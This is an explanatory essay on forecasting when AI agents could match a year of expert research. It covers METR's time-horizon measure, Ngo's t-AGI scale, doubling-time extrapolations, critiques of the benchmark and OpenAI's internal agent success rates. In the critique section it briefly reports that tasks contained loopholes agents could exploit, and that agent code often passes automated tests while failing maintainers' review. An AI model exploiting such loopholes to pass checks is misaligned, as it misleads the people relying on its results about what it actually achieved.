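# When AI models could do a year of expert research work, and how much faster thinking matters

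## What it means to do a year of expert research work

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write new text. When a model can use tools, such as running code and searching the web, it can work through a task in many steps and is called an agent. Agents already do part of the work in software, mathematics and AI research. People can only forecast how much more of it agents will take over, and when.

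One of the stronger forecasts is that within about seven years (December 2026 to the end of 2033), AI models will match what an expert researcher achieves in a year, on every kind of research task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, makes a milder forecast in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. If recent trends hold, agents may in under a decade match human researchers on hard projects that take several months. The seven-year forecast extends this to a full year of work and to every kind of research.

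A year of expert research work means the work a human expert would do in about 2,000 hours. This figure follows from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who count a month of work as 167 hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because people cannot work around the clock. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from mixing up the person's hours with the model's running time. A model running day and night would reach 2,000 hours in twelve weeks, but the measure is how long the work would take a person.

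### The t-AGI scale

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can do whatever intellectual work people can. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that a yes-or-no test for it became less useful as systems got closer. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a sliding scale instead. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Ngo's examples give a feel for the rungs:

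| Time the expert has | Tasks on which the system would have to win |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, intuitions about everyday physics, recognising objects, spotting bad grammar |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, legal opinions |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, business deals, new apps, running experiments, reviewing papers |
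| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, mastering a new field, making new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo places running an experiment at one day and making a discovery at one month, so a 1-year AGI is meant to be a researcher who can do more than produce the occasional result. He says little about the one-year level. Some projects take people much longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he thinks they can almost always be split into parts that people can do without understanding the whole, though others dispute this.

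The time limit applies only to the human. In the discussion under the post, Ngo says the comparison is between what an AI can do in any amount of time and what people can do in a bounded amount. He also leaves open how many copies of the system can run. He reasons that the hard part is usually getting an AI to do a task at all, and that once it can, the task should need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. This is a guess, and it would be wrong for a system that needed a whole data centre to match an expert's year of work.

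The scale has a second number for groups of people. A (t,n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and Ngo reserves the word superintelligence for something like a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. The seven-year forecast is for n = 1. Teams do much of research, so a system could match a lone expert's year of work and still fall well short of what a ten-person laboratory does in a year. But Ngo expects the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. For the first system to match an expert's year, those would be tasks that take 20 hours, or two and a half working days.

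### One project, its results, or 2,000 hours of thought

"A year of expert work" can mean a single project that takes an expert a year. It can also mean the results an expert would produce in that year, even if thousands of copies of a model produce them by working in parallel. People also use it to mean 2,000 hours of thinking about anything.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each one-percent speedup, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If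 that rate held, a year of expert work on the speedrun would produce about 125 such speedups, which compound to training three and a half times as fast.

If one agent takes the assignment, remembers in month six what failed in month one, and ends up making training three and a half times as fast, it has done the year-long project. Ten thousand copies might reach the same speed by each trying one small change while a script keeps the changes that help. Together they would have delivered the year's results, although no copy did work that would take an expert more than a day or two. But if the copies keep finding the same few changes, they may do far more than 2,000 hours of thinking and make only a week's progress.

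Something like the last case happened in early 2026. Agents could then find improvements to the best existing algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, according to *Does AI speed up research?*, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. In METR's speedrun test, as reported by The Decoder, six models had up to $10,000 a run and started from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The two best models improved on it by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR used such results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI buy the same improvement, and got figures between $0 and $3,300. That measure fits the "any route" meaning because it compares what a gain costs, however it was reached. Newer models may well do better.

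A system that can carry out the whole project can also deliver its results, but it's possible to deliver the results without being able to carry out the project. The amount of thinking a system does doesn't show whether it can do either, because much of that thinking can be wasted, as with the ten thousand copies, and a good system may need less of it than a person does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents often write code in one go that people would write by trial and error, and that agents have to look up fewer things.

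The seven-year forecast is about what an expert achieves, so any way of getting the same results counts. The same is true of Ngo's scale, because it doesn't specify the number of copies. METR instead defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially cut into independent parts, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR's evidence therefore bears most directly on the single long project, which is the hardest of the three to pass.

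### Every task, and each field's own expert

Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts at most tasks. The forecast is easier to meet in one respect, since a model only has to match an expert, though Ngo doubts that the exact threshold matters much. It is much harder to meet in another, because it covers all tasks, so a single failure would rule a system out, whereas Ngo's definition allows many.

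Success rates vary widely between tasks even inside one company, and performance varies more between domains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents, working alone, had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the software that serves finished models. One of the 2025 study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times lower. If that gap persisted, a model that could do a full work-year of programming would manage 20 to 50 hours of work that depends on looking at a screen. Fields that rely on images or instruments could lag by years.

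This is also why a score on test tasks does not place a model on Ngo's scale. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why so little everyday work had been automated if AI could really do most hour-long tasks. Ho gave the example of emails, which people still write even though most take less than an hour. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their forecasts are for a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is different from a 1-month AGI.

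How long a task takes also depends on who does it. A specialist can need far less time than a clever generalist who must first learn the field. Much of the difference is context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same study, defines context as knowledge that experienced staff use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For instance, the maintainer of a software package remembers earlier bugs and can guess where a new one comes from. When METR gave outside contractors a small set of its own repair jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

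METR's task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time an insider would. If the ratio between contractors' and insiders' times held for long projects, 2,000 hours of a newcomer's work would take an insider between 110 and 400 hours, or roughly three to ten weeks. The ratio probably shrinks on long projects, because someone who spends a year on a project stops being a newcomer, but nobody has measured by how much. The forecast, however, is about an expert, meaning someone who already knows the field.

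One reader of Ngo's post objected that such a person has already trained for years before the year begins. Becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes far more than a year. A system that could fill every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for people. Steven Byrnes made a related objection. After spending a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would behave, Byrnes could immediately answer questions about the design, including ones that had never come up before. The achievement was building up the concepts during that time, which a one-second test of the answers would miss.

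Ngo replied that the learning should count as part of the task. Under the framework, a month of original lidar research requires a 1-month AGI, and his examples of one-month tasks already include mastering a new field. He argued that it is unfair to quiz a model on the details one specialist has just been studying, because the model will know things about lidar that the specialist does not. Byrnes still thought that what a person does during the month matters more than its length. He thought models might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but that a month of original research was beyond language models altogether. Ngo agreed that models would not master all month-long tasks at once, though he expected them to do so closer together in time than one would otherwise think.

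The reply works well for expertise built during a project, but less well for expertise that takes a decade to build. In an established field, a model can pick up much of that longer-term expertise from its training, which covers more text than any specialist could read. A new field has little to train on, so a system that can do a year's work may not develop the expertise a person would have after five years.

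### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody has run the comparison that Ngo's definition describes, between a model and most experts on most tasks. METR measures something narrower, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

The 2025 study used 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored every attempt. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours.

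People do the tasks first and are timed. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. They excluded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long instead of the two and a half that an ordinary average would give, so a single slow worker distorts the figure less. Leaving out failures discards information, because a skilled person's failure is a sign that a task is hard. David Rein, a co-author, acknowledged this in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, but said that METR would need more attempts at each task to use that information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks in the later set of 228 typically had only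 about four human attempts each, and that for 29% of tasks METR had to use a value supplied by an expert instead.

Filan's deeper worry was that the time a task takes people may not reflect its difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation take about as long to do it as people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand take to do that, yet the equation is surely harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out, since models could already solve olympiad problems while struggling with errands. Task length was meant to capture something closer to the number of actions a job requires. That is reasonable, but it makes a long time horizon weak evidence of deep specialist knowledge, and a year of expert research requires that knowledge as well as the ability to complete long tasks.

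Next, each model attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model, with success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

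p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the exponent is zero and p is one half. The logarithm makes every doubling in length count as an equal step. This is a simplification. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

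Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of ten hours. For β use 0.6, roughly the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original tasks. The formula then yields:

| Length of task in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 2.5 hours | 77% |
| 2 hours | 80% |

Halving the task from ten hours to five raises the success rate by only 15 points, from 50% to 65%. To reach 80%, the odds of success must go from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises the log-odds by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Each halving raises them by 0.6, so the task must halve 2.3 times, which makes it about five times shorter. The 80% horizon is therefore two hours. In Kwa and colleagues' real data, 80% horizons were likewise four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

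The slope is gentle because tasks that take people equally long can differ enormously in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that the agent always fails are less common at shorter lengths, but they become rare only among much shorter tasks. The curve compares different tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such a comparison cannot separate how risk develops within a task from how tasks differ. The curve therefore doesn't show that the risk of failure mounts hour by hour during a long job.

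The choice of reliability matters a good deal for the seven-year forecast. On this slope, a model that succeeds at 80% of work-year tasks needs a 50% horizon of about 10,000 hours, or five work-years. The 2.3 extra doublings would take 16 months at seven months each, the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. The factor of five is uncertain. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from the models' own performance, puts it at about three, and METR warns that its curve has too few parameters to measure the 50% and 80% horizons independently. The formula would give the invented model a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but METR does not think its data can support a figure at that level.

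The formula doesn't include the time the model itself takes. A horizon of ten hours describes tasks that take people ten hours. The model may finish them in one, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The same model on chips that run ten times as fast would give the same answers in a tenth of the time, so h would not change. There is one minor exception, which is that runs have a time limit, so a model slow enough to hit it could gain from extra speed. Whether a faster model could use the time it saves to think for longer, and so succeed at more tasks, is a separate question.

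A horizon of a work-year would be hard to interpret even if somebody measured one. The longest tasks in the 2025 study took people about 30 hours, and a work-year is nearly 70 times that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most jobs that last months also involve other people, whereas the tasks in the original suite are self-contained. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the model could replace a person who gets a manager's usual feedback for three years, or that it could do the job with no feedback. None of the tasks then in the suite involved going back and forth with a human, so by METR's account the question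 had no right answer.

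## The case for arrival within seven years

The case for early arrival rests mostly on the growth in the length of software tasks that AI models can handle. Around 2020, the best language models could handle tasks that take a person a few seconds. By late 2026, they could reportedly handle tasks that take a working week. If this growth continues for a few more years, models will be able to handle tasks that take a work-year well before the end of 2033.

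People who find this convincing think the length of a task is what holds agents back, though they accept that tasks differ in other ways. When Kwa and colleagues announced the measure in March 2025, they observed that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the skill or knowledge for any single step. That would explain why the models of the time could not reliably do the fairly low-skilled work of a remote executive assistant. On this view, models already have much of a researcher's knowledge, and each doubling of the horizon lets them apply it to longer projects.

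### From 30 seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% time horizons for several leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Later reports extend the series.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
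| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The Mythos figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which also reports METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. The last row matters most for the forecast but has the weakest source. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) passed on a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take humans about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

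Both numbers look plausible. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that works on AI safety, used Anthropic's index of model capability to estimate that the best available models can manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, though in the same essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he disputes what such figures mean for real work. Going from GPT-5's three hours to a 40-hour week takes 3.7 doublings. These took at most 15 months, so the average doubling took about four months or less.

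Estimates of the pace have risen. METR's original data showed a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks with more long ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, took from those results a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. A fit to all leading models since 2023 in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives 129 days, or 4.2 months.

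Some of this acceleration could come from the choice of tasks, and METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measures time horizons on a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds that they double every 4.8 months, with a 95% range of 3.8 to 5.8. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, including METR's time horizon, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such speedup on WeirdML, where models work without outside tools, though it had little early data there. Growth is therefore fast on more than METR's tasks, but the evidence for acceleration comes mainly from fields where a computer can check the answer.

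The horizons are much less certain than their growth. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left too few failures to set an upper limit. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The same model's horizon on WeirdML is 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

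*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, posted 29 November 2026) found the same pattern after redoing METR's calculation to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow as a group, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

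Stronger people may have done the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If so, their times make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

Errors of this size matter less for a seven-year forecast than for judging a single model. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest pace. Lee points out that this is too wide to tell whether one model marks an acceleration, but it shifts the arrival of a work-year by only about a year.

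Even forecasters who follow the trend closely have struggled to keep up with it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the leading horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she already thought these numbers much too conservative. The reported work week is at the top of her January range.

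### How many doublings remain

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a 40-hour week, and it takes about 5.6 doublings to grow 50-fold. The waiting time in months is

months = d × log₂(2,000 / h)

where d is the doubling time in months and h is today's horizon in hours. The table counts from November 2026. Its last column assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the worked example for METR's curve, which adds 2.3 doublings.

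| Doubling time | Basis | Work-year at 50% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Latest reported pace | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 4.2 months | Leading models since 2023 | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| 4.8 months | WeirdML | February 2029 | January 2030 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend | March 2030 | July 2031 |
| 15 months | Slower than any measured trend | December 2033 | November 2036 |

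At 50% success, the trend reaches a year of expert work by the end of 2033 unless the doubling time averages more than about 15 months. That is more than twice the doubling time in METR's original trend and about four times the latest one. At 80% success, the limit is just under 11 months. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than reported, the limit at 50% falls to about 12.5 months.

The slowdown could also be gradual. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before. The sixth doubling would take more than two years, but the horizon would still pass 2,000 hours in spring 2032.

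There are good reasons to expect some slowing. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Companies could increase this practice very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, and expanding that total at the present rate beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The essay therefore forecast a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027. The reported 3.6 months suggests this slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

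The same essay argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could max out METR's benchmark without amounting to AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. A return to the old pace would delay arrival by only about 20 months, which isn't enough to defeat a forecast of arrival by 2033. Anyone who doubts that forecast has to expect a much deeper slowdown or argue that the benchmark doesn't measure research ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the second argument, because agents inside AI companies are 80% reliable only on tasks that take people minutes.

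The seven-year forecast has a much smaller margin if it has to cover every kind of research. If horizons for screen-based work stayed 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and both doubled at the same rate, screen-based work would need five to seven more doublings than software to reach a work-year. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would still get there in 2030. With a doubling every seven months, it would get there between April 2033 and January 2034, at the end of the seven-year window.

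### Whether each doubling is the same size of step

The table, like METR's curve, assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, so the step from 40 hours to 80 equals the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. They estimated the difficulty of each of 228 tasks from how 26 AI models did on it. To test the curve's predictions, they fitted it on four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. On average, their method did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

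The fitted curve is close to straight apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which the leading models have already passed. The tenfold gain from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 took 21 months and lay mostly inside that stretch, so it was a smaller advance than it looks. The 60-fold gain from o1 to GPT-6 Astra took less than two years and covered task lengths at which difficulty rises with length, at least as far as the data go. Recent progress is therefore more impressive than METR's chart makes it seem.

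Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They fit their curve without using release dates, and for the strongest models their curves nearly coincide with METR's. They also estimated each model's ability on the tasks without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to track an ability that has been rising steadily. Converting that ability into hours is doubtful beyond about 30 hours, where the data stop. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line.

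The extrapolation depends on guesses that ability will keep rising at its recent pace and that each further doubling in task length will take as much extra ability as the last. If each doubling beyond 40 hours instead takes twice as much extra ability as the doublings before it, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2, and a work-year arrives in the spring of 2030. To push the date past 2033, each doubling would have to take more than four times as much, or a little over twice as much if ability also slowed to its original pace. Doublings could just as well become easier again, in which case the horizon would grow from weeks to years with little extra ability.

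Another unit of measurement would not solve this. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, and that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse.

### Ngo and Kokotajlo on the shape of the curve

Richard Ngo and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the shape of this curve in 2023, in the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Kokotajlo asked how long it would be until an AI could pursue goals coherently over several days. In what he called a very haphazard answer, Ngo put systems at about one second and a day at about 10,000 seconds. He reasoned that if that time grew tenfold every 18 months, as he thought it might, coherence over several days was six or seven years away. He added that more careful case studies could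 probably persuade him to double or halve the 18 months.

Ngo stopped at days, but his rate can be extended to a work-year, which is 7.2 million seconds, or nearly seven factors of ten above one second. At 18 months per factor of ten, that takes 10.3 years. Counting from the spring of 2023, models would reach a work-year in mid-2033, just inside the seven-year window. The date would be 2028 if each factor took nine months, and 2043 if each took three years.

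A tenfold increase every 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months, which is faster than METR's original trend, but Ngo's forecast arrives later because it starts lower. METR's figure for GPT-4, from the same spring, is four minutes. That figure is for software tasks at 50% success, while Ngo was thinking of most cognitive tasks and of beating most experts. Starting from four minutes, his rate would reach a work-year around the end of 2029, so the broader definition delays his forecast by about three and a half years. Ngo was more optimistic in his post than in his comment. In the post he put 1-hour AGI only a couple of years away, but at tenfold every 18 months models would not have reached an hour until 2028.

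Kokotajlo expected the gains to start slowly and then accelerate, for two reasons. He thought that once AIs were very good at all tasks that take 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, a little more scaling and tuning would let them do much longer ones. He also expected AIs that good to do a large part of AI research. That would speed up progress, so AIs would be able to do 10,000-second tasks within a year, which would speed up research again.

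They differed partly over how much practice on long tasks a model needs. Ngo's post gives reasons to think that long tasks are hard to learn. Training on them takes more computing power and more real-world time, so developers can gather less data, and the longer a model works, the further it drifts from the situations in its training. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and finish with a little practice on long ones. He put the computation needed at around 10²⁹ operations. He believed that others, including Cotra, expected models to need a great deal of practice on long tasks, and so had in mind something like 10³⁶ operations, ten million times as many.

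The evidence since then supports Kokotajlo on the pace more than on his first reason for it. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. But estimates were already between three and four months in early 2026, and the November figure is 3.6 months. A single speed-up around 2024 fits these numbers at least as well as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

Kokotajlo's first reason also implies that difficulty levels off above half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian found the opposite on software tasks, where difficulty is flat below 30 minutes and climbs after that. This doesn't refute him, because his claim was about AIs that had mastered practically all half-hour intellectual tasks, and models still fail at many short ones outside software. But nobody has yet seen the levelling-off that would let models do a year of work much sooner than the table suggests.

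### Whether a one-year horizon would be enough

Some people who accept the trend doubt that a one-year horizon at 50% success would let AI take over research. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that models would have six-month horizons in early 2028 if the pace held, and that this would make AI companies' own research and development only about twice as fast. In a simple model by Thomas Kwa, described in a research note listed in METR's *Notes*, AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. At the latest pace, the horizon would pass a work-year four years before that.

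The most obvious problem with a 50% success rate is that somebody has to find out which projects failed. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that users need a higher rate when success is hard to check or failure does serious harm. Software is fairly easy to check and repair, since programmers can run tests and keep backups. A subtle flaw in a year-long study is harder to find, and other work may build on the study before anyone notices. If three projects each depend on the one before and each has an even chance of being sound, all three are sound one time in eight. At 80% each, the chance is about one in two.

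A model that succeeds at 50% of METR's tasks of a given length may also succeed less often on work of that length in a real workplace. Lee notes that there, the goal may shift during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Even in software, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automated tests. If the same held for long projects, a measured success rate of 50% would be about 25% when judged by an expert.

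On the other hand, many year-long research projects by competent people fail, and METR bases its task lengths only on people who finished. The seven-year forecast is that a model will match an expert, which is less demanding than running a research programme without people. For some kinds of research, a model with an even chance of finishing a year-long project might already be as good as an expert.

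Running more copies of a model could make up for some of the failures, provided someone can recognise a success. But a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Four tries at a 50% task would give a 94% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but the chance is lower when failures tend to repeat, so extra copies would rescue fewer year-long projects than the 50% figure suggests.

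## The case for a longer wait

Sceptics of the early forecast say it wrongly treats METR's test tasks as a fair sample of research, because the tasks are much cleaner than research and models do far worse on real work. Their best evidence comes from the AI companies. On METR's tasks, the leading models reportedly succeed half the time at jobs that take a person a week. But when OpenAI's researchers give agents a job that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish it without help slightly less than half the time.

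### The critics of METR's test

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from weaknesses that Kwa and colleagues listed in their own tasks. A program scores every attempt, which leaves little room for open-ended questions or for deciding what is worth doing. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and it seldom has to ration a scarce resource. Single mistakes rarely ruin the job, and the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. These simplifications don't apply to a scientist who has one batch of samples and a rival about to publish.

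Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored their longer tasks on them. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The figure is now out of date, because the models were from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues also found that success was rising about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. If that still holds, messiness delays the date when models can do a year of work but doesn't change how fast they improve.

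Automatic scoring can also overstate what models can do, and this problem may be getting worse. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that tests contain. To avoid overstating their abilities, METR would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. METR has partly conceded the point, since it found that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes automated tests. In a progress report, METR (2026) says it is still studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact.

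Witkin's harshest criticism is about the people METR timed. For the 97 tasks that cover most of the chart's range, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour. Witkin thinks hourly pay rewarded slow work, which would make the tasks look longer and the models look more capable.

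But the bonuses gave testers a reason to work quickly. A tester paid $100 an hour, on a task that took testers four hours on average, earned an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. Working an hour longer than necessary earned $100 but put the $400 at risk. Even if the testers were slow as a group, the doubling time would barely change.

METR has answered some complaints by changing the test. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. By February, the new set was nearly too easy to measure the best models. In March, METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%,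 which is only about a third of a doubling.

Some models may also have seen the answers. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 families of tasks in this part of the test, and 11 of them have solutions anyone can find online. Memorising a solution makes a model look more capable than it is, and unevenly so. But memorised solutions can't easily explain rising success inside OpenAI, where researchers mostly ask for things nobody has published.

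Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, had also noted that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more. The choice of bar can change how a model compares with earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record when METR published it in late 2025. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

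METR also publishes 80% horizons, and Witkin grants that they have grown about as fast as the 50% horizons. At OpenAI, the two seem to have grown at different rates, and much of the case for a longer wait depends on that difference.

Marcus also complains that the chart covers only software. He doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discuss its plot sensibly. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, which help most in programming and mathematics. METR responds by pointing to its comparison of domains, which found exponential growth outside software as well, though screen-based work lags far behind.

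Most of these replies defend the estimated pace of progress but concede that the estimated level may be too high. Data from real workplaces can test both estimates.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures come from requests its researchers made to coding agents at work. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the company grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

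The 18 November update uses a stricter standard. Success now means the agent finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI also broke the rates down by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of job, so the rows may overlap.

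| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train and take tests | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest rates are for building software, the field in which METR measures its long horizons. So the gap between tests and work isn't only due to differences between programming and other fields. The rates also don't capture every failure, because TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

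In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction. The November success rates are for work done without that help, so a 35% rate on jobs of less than a day is compatible with OpenAI's claim.

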